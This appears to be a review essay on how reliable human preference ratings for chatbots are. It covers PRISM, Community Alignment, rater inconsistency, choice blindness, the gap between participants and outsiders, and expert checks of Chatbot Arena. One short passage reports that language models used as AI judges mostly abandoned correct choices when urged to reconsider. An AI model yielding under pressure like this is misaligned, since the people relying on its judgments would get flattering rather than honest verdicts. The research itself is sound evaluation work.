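Two large public datasets show why AI developers, like polling firms, should worry about their samples as much as their questions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the first, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, including UK and US samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 recruitment drives in other countries, because otherwise European and North American workers would have filled most of the places.

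PRISM's participants typed their own questions into a chat window and got answers from up to four of 21 models at once. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made an answer good. This made them more like real users than most paid raters are, although Kirk and colleagues steered them toward values and controversial subjects in two thirds of their conversations.

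Model rankings varied with who the participants were and what they talked about. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Another model did very well on controversial topics but not when people could ask about anything. Even the most popular model among the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared alongside others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less.

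Some of these differences are probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, and splitting 1,500 people by region makes some groups small. The overall result is still convincing because people with different views also scored answers to nearly identical questions differently.

The second dataset is Community Alignment, from Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a survey of 15,000 people, which the polling company YouGov ran with nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers had edited three of the responses to reflect different values. For example, someone grieving a loss might get a religious answer or a secular one.

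People's choices varied widely within every country. Some of that spread must be noise, because each person's score on a value came from only about seven choices. If someone picked at random among answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their average over seven choices would usually fall between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise less easily explains the contrast with AI models. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned toward secular and individualist values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

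In a standard rating task, raters compare responses that one or more models wrote independently. In 60–80% of cases, none of four such responses expressed traditional values or put security first. A religious rater and a secular rater would then have to choose among four secular answers, and might well pick the same one. Raters and users could therefore agree closely in such a test simply because neither group saw an answer that would have divided them. A better sample of raters can't solve this problem.

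Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a cheap remedy, which was to ask one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets, up from 15%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, which differs from PRISM in several other ways:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Recruitment | Prolific | A data-labeling platform |
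| Hourly pay | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |
| Where people came from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Comparisons by the median participant | 19 | 67 |

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question. PRISM has only one person per prompt. Neither dataset is a sample of chatbot users, and matching participants to a census doesn't make it one, because chatbot users are not a cross-section of the population.

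### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a spectrum from no signal to a strong one, and recommend a different treatment for each kind:

| Kind of answer | What it tells the developer | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing about the rater's values | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Something, but it depends on the moment | Ask the question better and interpret with care |
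| Measurement artifact, such as a misread scale | Nothing, because the task failed | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though it may not be firm | Use it for training and keep differences between people |

A developer can't tell these apart from a single label, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. The first three test whether a rater gives the same answer when the item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the two responses swap places. The fourth tests whether a rater's answers to different items about the same value are consistent with each other. None of these checks would catch a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way.

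In the PRISM data, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) that one person gave to responses to near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This overstates the problem, because more than half of those 136 pairs involved different responses, which a person may reasonably score differently. Requiring the same prompt, response and model left 44 cases. In one, a participant typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another participant scored a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

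Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the 44 cases include only people who had changed their scores. PRISM participants also scored opening replies beside up to three others, so someone with a real opinion might give a plain greeting 100 when the other replies are odd and 50 when they are friendlier.

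For their second check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people in the United States scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The raters saw only the prompts, not AI responses (Li, Mire and colleagues, *PluriHarms*, 2026). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for a harmless pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied and 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

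The reactor example is ambiguous. The average score also differed between the two versions, by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a real difference. One version asks for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximize power output, which may sound less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

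The sample is small, but these people were judging answers to their own questions, so not knowing what the asker wanted can't explain their changes of mind. Their inconsistency also limits how often anyone else could match their choices. If each person leans toward one answer in a pair and picks it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, the same figure as in the study. A rater who always knew which way the person leaned would still match only 80% of that person's choices. Raters who matched users 70% of the time could therefore improve by at most 10 points, not 30.

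### Removing the inconsistent raters

If some raters are inconsistent, the obvious response is to leave them out. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

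A ratio well below 1 means that the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the scores. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, income and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen such people out in advance.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by this amount and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters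 and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it on 11.

Even the smaller shift matters, because the two halves should have had about the same average if inconsistency were pure noise. But the ratio may penalize raters for distinguishing mild prompts from horrifying ones, since a theme can include both. A rater who scores a mild prompt about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 90 has high variance within the theme, while a rater who scores both 90 looks perfectly consistent. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters and keep those who react to the topic alone, which would also explain why the "consistent" half finds more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody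 has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

Their simpler proposal is more promising. A developer would show each rater some old items again, about 5–8% of the total, which would add roughly $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individual raters. A rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score 50% or 90% on 20 repeats. The repeats would still be enough to estimate the consistency of the whole group, which is what a comparison with users needs.

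### Swapped choices

Wu used a trick from psychology to test how attached raters are to their choices. In a 2005 experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

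Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot responses to compare. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for its "specific and accurate information", though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

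The reasons people wrote make the result less dramatic. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason fitted the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered what they liked and didn't read the new page closely. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". People clearly defended the swapped response in only 21% of the swaps. The swap also came after the choice, so the original label would have been correct in a real project. Wu's experiment is good evidence that raters don't hold their choices very firmly and that asking for reasons is a poor check on quality, but it doesn't show that 91% of labels are meaningless.

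Participants' real choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time.

Wu also tested how much bad labels harm a reward model by reversing some labels before training. Reversing 10% at random cut the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses. Reversing 30% did far more damage when Wu picked the closest pairs than when he picked the easiest ones. Close pairs are also the ones people judge least consistently, as the retest of slight preferences suggested.

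Using AI judges instead of people doesn't remove the problem. When Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite of what they actually chose, nine almost always objected. But when he reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, they typically gave in more than 90% of the time.

### How noise lowers agreement with users

All this unsteadiness has a predictable effect on comparisons between raters and users. Suppose a rater and a user each score the same large set of responses. Each score is the person's steady opinion plus random error:

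$$X = T_X + E_X, \qquad Y = T_Y + E_Y$$

If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the opinions, they add nothing to the covariance of the two sets of scores. They do add to each set's variance, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The observed correlation is therefore too low, by an amount that depends on the reliability of each set of scores:

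$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the amount by which unreliable scores lower a correlation. In an invented example, the steady opinions of raters and users correlate at 0.8, which is close agreement. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the users' scores have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.6) = 0.34. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that raters and users want quite different things.

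Averaging several raters helps because their random errors partly cancel out. The reliability of an average of $n$ raters is

$$\text{reliability}_n = \frac{n \times \text{reliability}_1}{1 + (n-1) \times \text{reliability}_1}$$

Three raters with a reliability of 0.3 each have a combined reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, which raises the observed correlation to about 0.46. Ten raters would raise the correlation to 0.56, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 0.62, because the users' scores would still be noisy.

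The same low figure can also reflect a real difference. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the observed correlation is again 0.34. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from the correlation alone, so they also need to measure the reliability of both groups' answers, ideally by asking some people the same questions twice.

Measuring reliability by agreement between raters is cheaper, but it counts real differences in taste as noise. If half the raters love jokes and the other half hate them, agreement will be low even if each rater is perfectly consistent. Correcting for this supposed noise would estimate how well the average rater matches users, but would hide that no actual rater has the average taste.

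Random errors in raters' answers matter less for training than for these comparisons, because a reward model learns from many thousands of labels and the errors largely cancel out. This helps explain how OpenAI could train InstructGPT successfully with raters who agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

### Bias that raters share

Averaging raters' scores reduces random errors but not errors the raters share. If every rater scores long answers ten points too high on a 100-point scale, the average will also be ten points too high, whether there are three raters or three thousand. Shared bias also makes raters look more reliable, because it makes them agree more.

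Suppose a rater's score is the sum of what users want, a bias that all raters share, and random error. Suppose also that the bias varies across responses as much as what users want does, and is unrelated to it. As the number of raters grows, the reliability of their average approaches 1, but its correlation with what users want never rises above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The remaining gap is a real difference between raters and users, which only evidence from users could reveal.

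Shared bias can come from the guidelines, the screen layout or the kind of person who takes the job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that it can also come from working conditions. Raters who work under constant pressure, or who spend their days reading disturbing material, may come to prefer different answers from the ones they would choose when rested. For example, they might reward warm reassurance more. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences would change in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and plan a way to test it, but have no data yet. A developer with access to work schedules could check part of it fairly easily by having the same raters judge the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift.

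## Studies in which participants and outsiders rate the same conversation

Researchers can find a bias that all raters share only by comparing raters with users. In the cleanest comparison, people talk to a chatbot and rate the conversation, then outsiders read the transcript and answer the same questions. Both groups judge the same conversations, so a difference in the mix of tasks can't explain a gap between their ratings.

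The two remaining explanations for the gap are that outsiders read the conversation instead of having it, and that they are different people with their own tastes. Checking whether outsiders agree with each other more than they agree with the participant helps separate these explanations. If they do, the conversation probably looks different to someone who took part in it. If they don't, differences in taste and careless rating may be enough to explain the gap.

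### 1,920 conversations rated twice

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, started from an existing collection of 1,920 conversations with four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Each participant received an emotion and a situation to act out, chatted for six turns, and then rated the chatbot on qualities such as politeness, empathy and likability, as well as overall on a three-point scale. In October 2023, Svikhnushina and Pu paid three outsiders per conversation, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to read the transcript and rate it in the same way.

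The outsiders barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The outsiders' alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

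Svikhnushina and Pu then compared the participants' ratings with the outsiders' ratings and with the scores OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same transcripts under detailed instructions. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match.

| Correlation with participants' ratings | Human outsiders | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
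| Single conversations (Spearman) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Chatbots' average scores (Pearson) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Chatbots' average scores (Spearman) | 0.61 | 0.83 |

GPT-4 also had only the transcripts, so its higher correlation shows that they contained a good deal of information about the participants' ratings that the human outsiders missed.

One reason may be that the workers rushed. The 720 accepted assignments work out to eight conversations each, and workers spent an average of 7.6 minutes on an assignment, which left less than a minute to read each conversation and answer all the questions about it. The researchers had already rejected another 244 assignments, a quarter of the total, for suspicious speed or contradictory answers.

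Noise of this kind keeps the correlation low. If alpha is a fair estimate of one outsider's reliability, the average of three outsiders has a reliability of about 0.27. By the attenuation formula, the correlation would then be only about 0.52 even if the outsiders' steady opinions matched the participants' perfectly. There is also no sign that outsiders agreed with each other more than with participants, as they would if being inside the conversation gave participants a different view. Even if the 0.32 comes from averaging all three outsiders, one outsider alone would have a correlation of about 0.20 with participants, which is higher than the 0.11 between outsiders. This comparison is rough because alpha and correlation are not quite the same measure.

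Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders' ratings do not reflect participants' experience well. This is right as a practical warning about quick, cheap ratings, but the overall correlation is weaker evidence that reading a conversation differs from having it.

The effect of mood is better evidence for that. Participants rated happy and sad conversations differently, and by different amounts for different chatbots, but outsiders' ratings showed no clear effect of mood. Noise alone can't easily explain this. The F statistic is about 1 when there is no real difference. When outsiders replaced participants, it fell from 258 to 85 for differences between chatbots and from 43 to 0.9 for the effect of mood. If the effect of mood had weakened in the same proportion as the differences between chatbots, its F statistic would have been about 14, which is still easy to detect. Acting out a happy or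 sad situation seems to have changed how participants saw the chatbots, in a way that outsiders who read the conversations didn't pick up.

### Why averages agree when single verdicts don't

A correlation of 0.97 between averages is compatible with one of 0.32 between single verdicts, because averaging produces this pattern whenever ratings are noisy and some systems are much worse than others. In an invented example, one chatbot is truly half a point better than another on the three-point scale, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If a rater judges one conversation with each chatbot, the better chatbot will get the lower score about a third of the time. Over 240 conversations with each, the error in each chatbot's average shrinks to about 0.05 points, so the half-point difference is obvious.

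The high Pearson correlation also hides disagreement about the order of the better chatbots. Suppose that participants and outsiders give four chatbots these invented average scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Outsiders | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.94, because both groups rate A much worse than the rest. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2, because the outsiders rank the three good chatbots in the reverse of the participants' order. A developer who relied on the outsiders' ratings would reject A but pick the participants' third choice.

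In the real data, too, outsiders' ratings clearly separated only one of the four chatbots from the others. The significance levels that Svikhnushina and Pu report are also consistent with a comparison of only eight averages, two for each chatbot, one from happy scenarios and one from sad ones. With eight averages, a Spearman correlation of 0.61 could easily arise by chance, and the gap between the human outsiders' 0.61 and GPT-4's 0.83 means little. GPT-4's advantage on single conversations is much more reliable because it is based on 1,920 of them.

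### Which qualities outsiders can judge

Outsiders may find some qualities of a conversation easier to judge than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, using 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They asked outsiders on Prolific to take the perspective of the person looking for a film and rate 18 qualities of the conversation. After removing careless raters, they had 1,053 sets of ratings from 117 people, about five per conversation.

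| Quality | Reliability of one outsider | Reliability of about five, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The outsiders were fairly consistent about whether the recommendations were useful and satisfying, at least when several people's ratings were averaged, but much less consistent about the social side of the conversation. The figure for humanness is low partly because both speakers in every conversation were human, so there can't have been much real variation for raters to detect. This explanation works less well for rapport, which varies a lot between pairs of people.

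The 18 ratings also contained far fewer than 18 separate judgments. Outsiders' ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell almost together. A transcript contains little direct evidence of whether someone would buy anything, so outsiders probably based that rating on their overall impression. This is called a halo effect, as when a teacher gives a likable pupil better marks for spelling. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about a few qualities instead of 18, which would save money and lose little. Rapport, humanness and novelty were more distinct from the general impression and so add more information, but two of them are the qualities that outsiders judge least consistently.

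Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the participants, so their figures show when outsiders agree with one another but not whether they are right. Five outsiders could all mistakenly judge that someone looking for a film was satisfied.

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected both kinds of rating to study whether people prefer a chatbot that writes the way they do. Workers on Mechanical Turk held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each, in which they either described an emotional experience they had had or asked about an assigned topic such as the piano. The researchers told some chatbots to imitate the user's style, told others to avoid it, and gave the rest no instructions about style. Users then rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. Three outsiders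 rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the users.

Users' ratings of similarity correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones). But outsiders' ratings of similarity were almost unrelated to users' ratings. The correlation was -0.28 for emotional conversations and 0.01 for factual ones, and with about 50 conversations of each kind, even -0.28 is barely distinguishable from zero.

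In one conversation, a user described getting ready to do their taxes, and the chatbot replied with phrases like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The user rated the similarity 2 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user started out formal and became more casual to fit in with the chatbot. To an outsider, the two speakers sounded alike by the end, but the user would have known who had done the adjusting, which a transcript can't show. This explanation is a guess about one person.

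A halo effect among the users could also explain much of the result. They rated liking and similarity in the same questionnaire, so enjoying the conversation may have led them to feel that the chatbot was "like me". In that case, the outsiders may have been the better judges of style, and the users' similarity ratings were a second measure of their enjoyment. A developer who took the 0.75 as proof that imitation pleases people could be badly misled.

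Outsiders did not predict users' liking very well either. The correlation between outsiders' own liking and users' liking was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for factual ones. In the factual conversations, outsiders' ratings of whether the chatbot was consistent correlated more strongly with users' liking, at 0.47, so it may be more useful to ask outsiders about things they can check in the text than to ask them to imagine being the user. However, the 0.47 figure was one of 32 correlations, and the equivalent for emotional conversations was only 0.17.

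An AI judge, GPT-4o, was no better at judging similarity. Its scores correlated at 0.17 with users' own ratings in both kinds of conversation, so GPT-4's success with overall verdicts does not extend to every quality.

### Thanks without gratitude

Emotion labels are the clearest case of outsiders agreeing with each other but not with the participant. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people in Belgium played customers with a complaint or question for a company such as an airline or an online shop. They believed they were writing to a chatbot, but a hidden person wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation toward a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards, participants labeled the emotions in their first conversation. Three outsiders also labeled one conversation from each participant, 838 messages in all.

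The outsiders agreed moderately with each other, with an alpha of 0.61, but the average alpha between an outsider and the participant was only 0.21. Noise among the outsiders can't explain a gap this large.

The outsiders agreed almost perfectly with each other about which messages expressed gratitude (alpha = 0.96), probably because they looked for words like "thank you". But of the messages that either the participant or an outsider labeled as grateful, both labeled only 28% that way, and only the outsider did for 56%. People also thank a company to be polite or to end the conversation. A developer who checked the labels by measuring agreement among the outsiders would have trusted the gratitude labels most.

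Outsiders often missed fear, relief and admiration. More than 70% of the labels for these feelings came from the participant alone. When participants reported relief, outsiders sometimes saw gratitude or joy instead.

Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in vocabulary. Outsiders often labeled messages with "desire", and in 91% of those cases the participant had not. Most people wouldn't call wanting a refund an emotion. Participants' own labels are also an uncertain standard, because participants were describing the feelings of a customer they had pretended to be. About a quarter of them strongly suspected or knew that they were writing to a person, which may have changed how they felt about a rude reply.

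### Users who overrate the help they get

Participants are not always the better judges. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) provided some of the early evidence in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, which introduced HALIE, a framework for testing language models with people instead of on their own. They compared four models, with crowd workers as the users. The models were far weaker than today's and included a large and a small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

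In one task, 39 workers edited news summaries that four models had drafted. They rated the large version of GPT-3 the most helpful, at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the small version. They also changed fewer words in the large version's summaries. But outsiders who read the unedited summaries judged 89% of the small version's to be consistent with the article, and only 65% of the large version's. The small version copied long stretches of the article, which helped it avoid mistakes but apparently made its drafts less useful to editors.

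The large version also seemed to learn from its users. The software showed each model the summaries its user had already edited, and people had to change less and less of the large version's summaries as the session went on. Outsiders who judged summaries one at a time could not have noticed this. However, users rated how helpful the model was while outsiders rated the accuracy and relevance of its text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perspective.

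In another task, 350 workers each spent half an hour solving a crossword puzzle with a model. They rated the large version of GPT-3 as clearly the most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters correct on only one. On another puzzle, its users did worse. The small version was rated second most helpful, yet its users filled in the fewest correct letters overall, 47% compared with 55% to 63% for the other models. Lee and colleagues suspect that users trusted fluent, confident mistakes. For example, the small version answered that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup, which France won.

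An outsider with an answer key would have judged this help more accurately than the people who received it. Whether participants' ratings should be the standard therefore depends on the question. Participants have better evidence about whether a reply comforted them, but they can't easily judge whether an answer they had to ask for is true. Participants and outsiders may also have disagreed on a third task, writing metaphors. Users were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with the large version, and outsiders rated those sentences among the worst, but with only 32 users the differences were not statistically significant.

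### Predicting what a participant would choose

Outsiders may do better if they try to predict the participant's answers instead of giving their own. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *AttuneBench*, as part of a larger project on emotional conversations. Eleven people in the United States held 200 conversations with eight AI models whose names they didn't know. Each conversation had a random topic, such as money or friends, but participants drew on their own lives instead of playing a part.

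After each conversation, participants went through it turn by turn. They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do. The model used these answers to write a second reply. Participants also wrote their own ideal reply, and compared the original reply, the model's second reply and their own in pairs.

In the pilot, three outsiders read seven of these conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. On the pairs, where guessing would give 50%, they were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time. On the yes-or-no questions about what participants wanted, they were right 74% to 81% of the time. Of 11 AI models tested on the pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 65% across all 200 conversations.

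By the check used above, these outsiders don't seem to have missed anything that only participants could see. They agreed with each other on 58% of the pairs and 75% of the yes-or-no questions, slightly less than they agreed with the participants on average (62% and 79%). With only seven conversations, this is weak evidence. The pairs are also an odd test of taste, because the participant wrote one of the replies in each set of three. An outsider could score well without understanding the participant, by recognizing the human-written reply and guessing that its author would prefer it.

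Outsiders did much worse at identifying what the participant had wanted from the conversation, such as advice, a chance to vent or company. The average overlap between their lists of goals and the participant's was between 0.07 and 0.19, where 1 means the lists are identical. Lubrano and colleagues note that the overlap may be low because the outsiders ticked too few boxes. If the result holds up, it would matter a great deal for paid rating, because practical advice is a poor reply to somebody who only wanted to complain.

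Knowing a participant's goal may not be enough to predict which reply they prefer, either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified participants' goals better than the other AI models, with an overlap of 0.71 across all 200 conversations, but it predicted their choices between replies only 47% of the time.

One of the three outsiders happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When asked again weeks later, this person matched 80% of their earlier yes-or-no answers and 60% of their earlier choices between replies, and gave a different answer about how well the model had suited the conversation. They were no better at reproducing their own choices between replies than at predicting strangers' choices in the other six conversations, which they did correctly 64% of the time.

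That result comes from one person and one conversation, with probably only about 15 pairs to compare. But it is consistent with the earlier retest, in which people repeated only 68% of their choices about answers to their own questions. An outsider who predicts 72% may therefore be close to the best anyone could do.

### Participants with assigned topics and roles

Most participants in these studies were crowd workers paid to talk to a chatbot about a subject they had not chosen. The comparisons are therefore limited evidence about real users, and they could overstate or understate how closely outsiders' ratings match those users' own.

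When participants act out a role, the gap between their ratings and outsiders' probably looks smaller than it would with real users. Someone playing a grieving widow has to imagine how she would take the chatbot's reply, much as an outsider does. A real widow would know things about her marriage and her week that she never typed, so outsiders might match her ratings less well than they matched the actor's. Low stakes probably also make the gap look smaller, since a worker who asks about pianos because the screen says "Piano" loses nothing if the answer is wrong.

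However, the rating task may create differences that would not arise in ordinary use. Participants in Lubrano and colleagues' project had so many questions to answer about every turn that they tended to keep their conversations short, and 162 of the 200 conversations had six turns or fewer. There were few participants, and three of them supplied 128 of the conversations. Some participants described past events as if they were happening now. Even so, this is the closest of these studies to ordinary use, because people talked about their own lives.

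Studies of real users often don't collect those users' own ratings. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), AI models wrote answers tailored to 47 people whose real chatbot conversations are in a public collection. Three paid outsiders found the tailored answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. The 47 people never saw the answers, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed. The paper says that, ideally, the person an answer is meant for should judge it.

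A better study would ask real users to rate a conversation they had started for their own reasons and then, with their permission, ask outsiders to rate it too. But people would probably be least willing to share conversations about illness, money or a failing marriage, where an outsider is most likely to misjudge what they needed.

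## Public comparison sites checked against expert raters

People who use public comparison sites ask AI models their own questions, judge the answers, and agree to let the site publish both. Researchers can then show the same answers to experts and see whether the experts make the same choices.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, in April 2023. It now goes by LMArena or Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote so that their reputations can't affect it. By January 2024 it had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

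The site turns votes into scores with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, but on the scale familiar from chess:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 20-point lead has a 53% chance of winning, and one with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. The ranking matters a good deal to developers. Google's chief scientist cited a high place on it to declare a new model a success, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal note in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024).

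### Voters and experts on the same battles

Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students act as expert raters for 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine.

Two later projects ran similar checks. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) used conversations about images that visitors had uploaded to Chatbot Arena, and had three PhD students judge 100 battles. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a site where visitors compare two computer programs and can run both before they vote. Two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 of the site's conversations and judged it again.

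| Battles | Voters agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| VisionArena, leaving out ties | 72% | 77% |
| BigCodeArena | 80% and 86% | 83% |

An agreement rate of 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement only if chance agreement is 50%, as it would be for two people tossing coins. Chance agreement is higher when one model is much better than the other. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, so an expert who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have matched about 81% of the votes, more than either real expert did.

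Kappa corrects for chance agreement. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Judging by how often each side chose GPT-4-Turbo, voters and experts would have agreed on 73% to 75% of the Llama battles by chance alone. That makes kappa about -0.1 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. For the GPT-3.5 battles, it is about 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are rough, partly because ties complicate the calculation, but they show much weaker agreement than "73% to 83%" implies. The experts' agreement with each other is also weaker on this measure, with a kappa of about 0.5 for the Llama battles and 0.2 for the GPT-3.5 battles.

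The Chatbot Arena check shows that voters and experts prefer the same model overall, but it is weak evidence that they agree about which particular answers were better. A leaderboard needs only the overall preference, and on that the two groups agree fairly well. Chou and colleagues scored the models once from 516 expert judgments and again from the site's votes, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. The true correlation may be higher, since 516 judgments spread over many pairs of models leave a lot of noise. But the models ranged from very good to poor, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

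BigCodeArena's agreement on single battles is much more convincing. Zhuo and colleagues report kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between voters and experts, and 0.67 between the experts. Being able to run the code probably helped, because voters and experts alike would mark down a program that crashes. Most of the AI judges they tested also matched the votes better after seeing what the programs did. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%.

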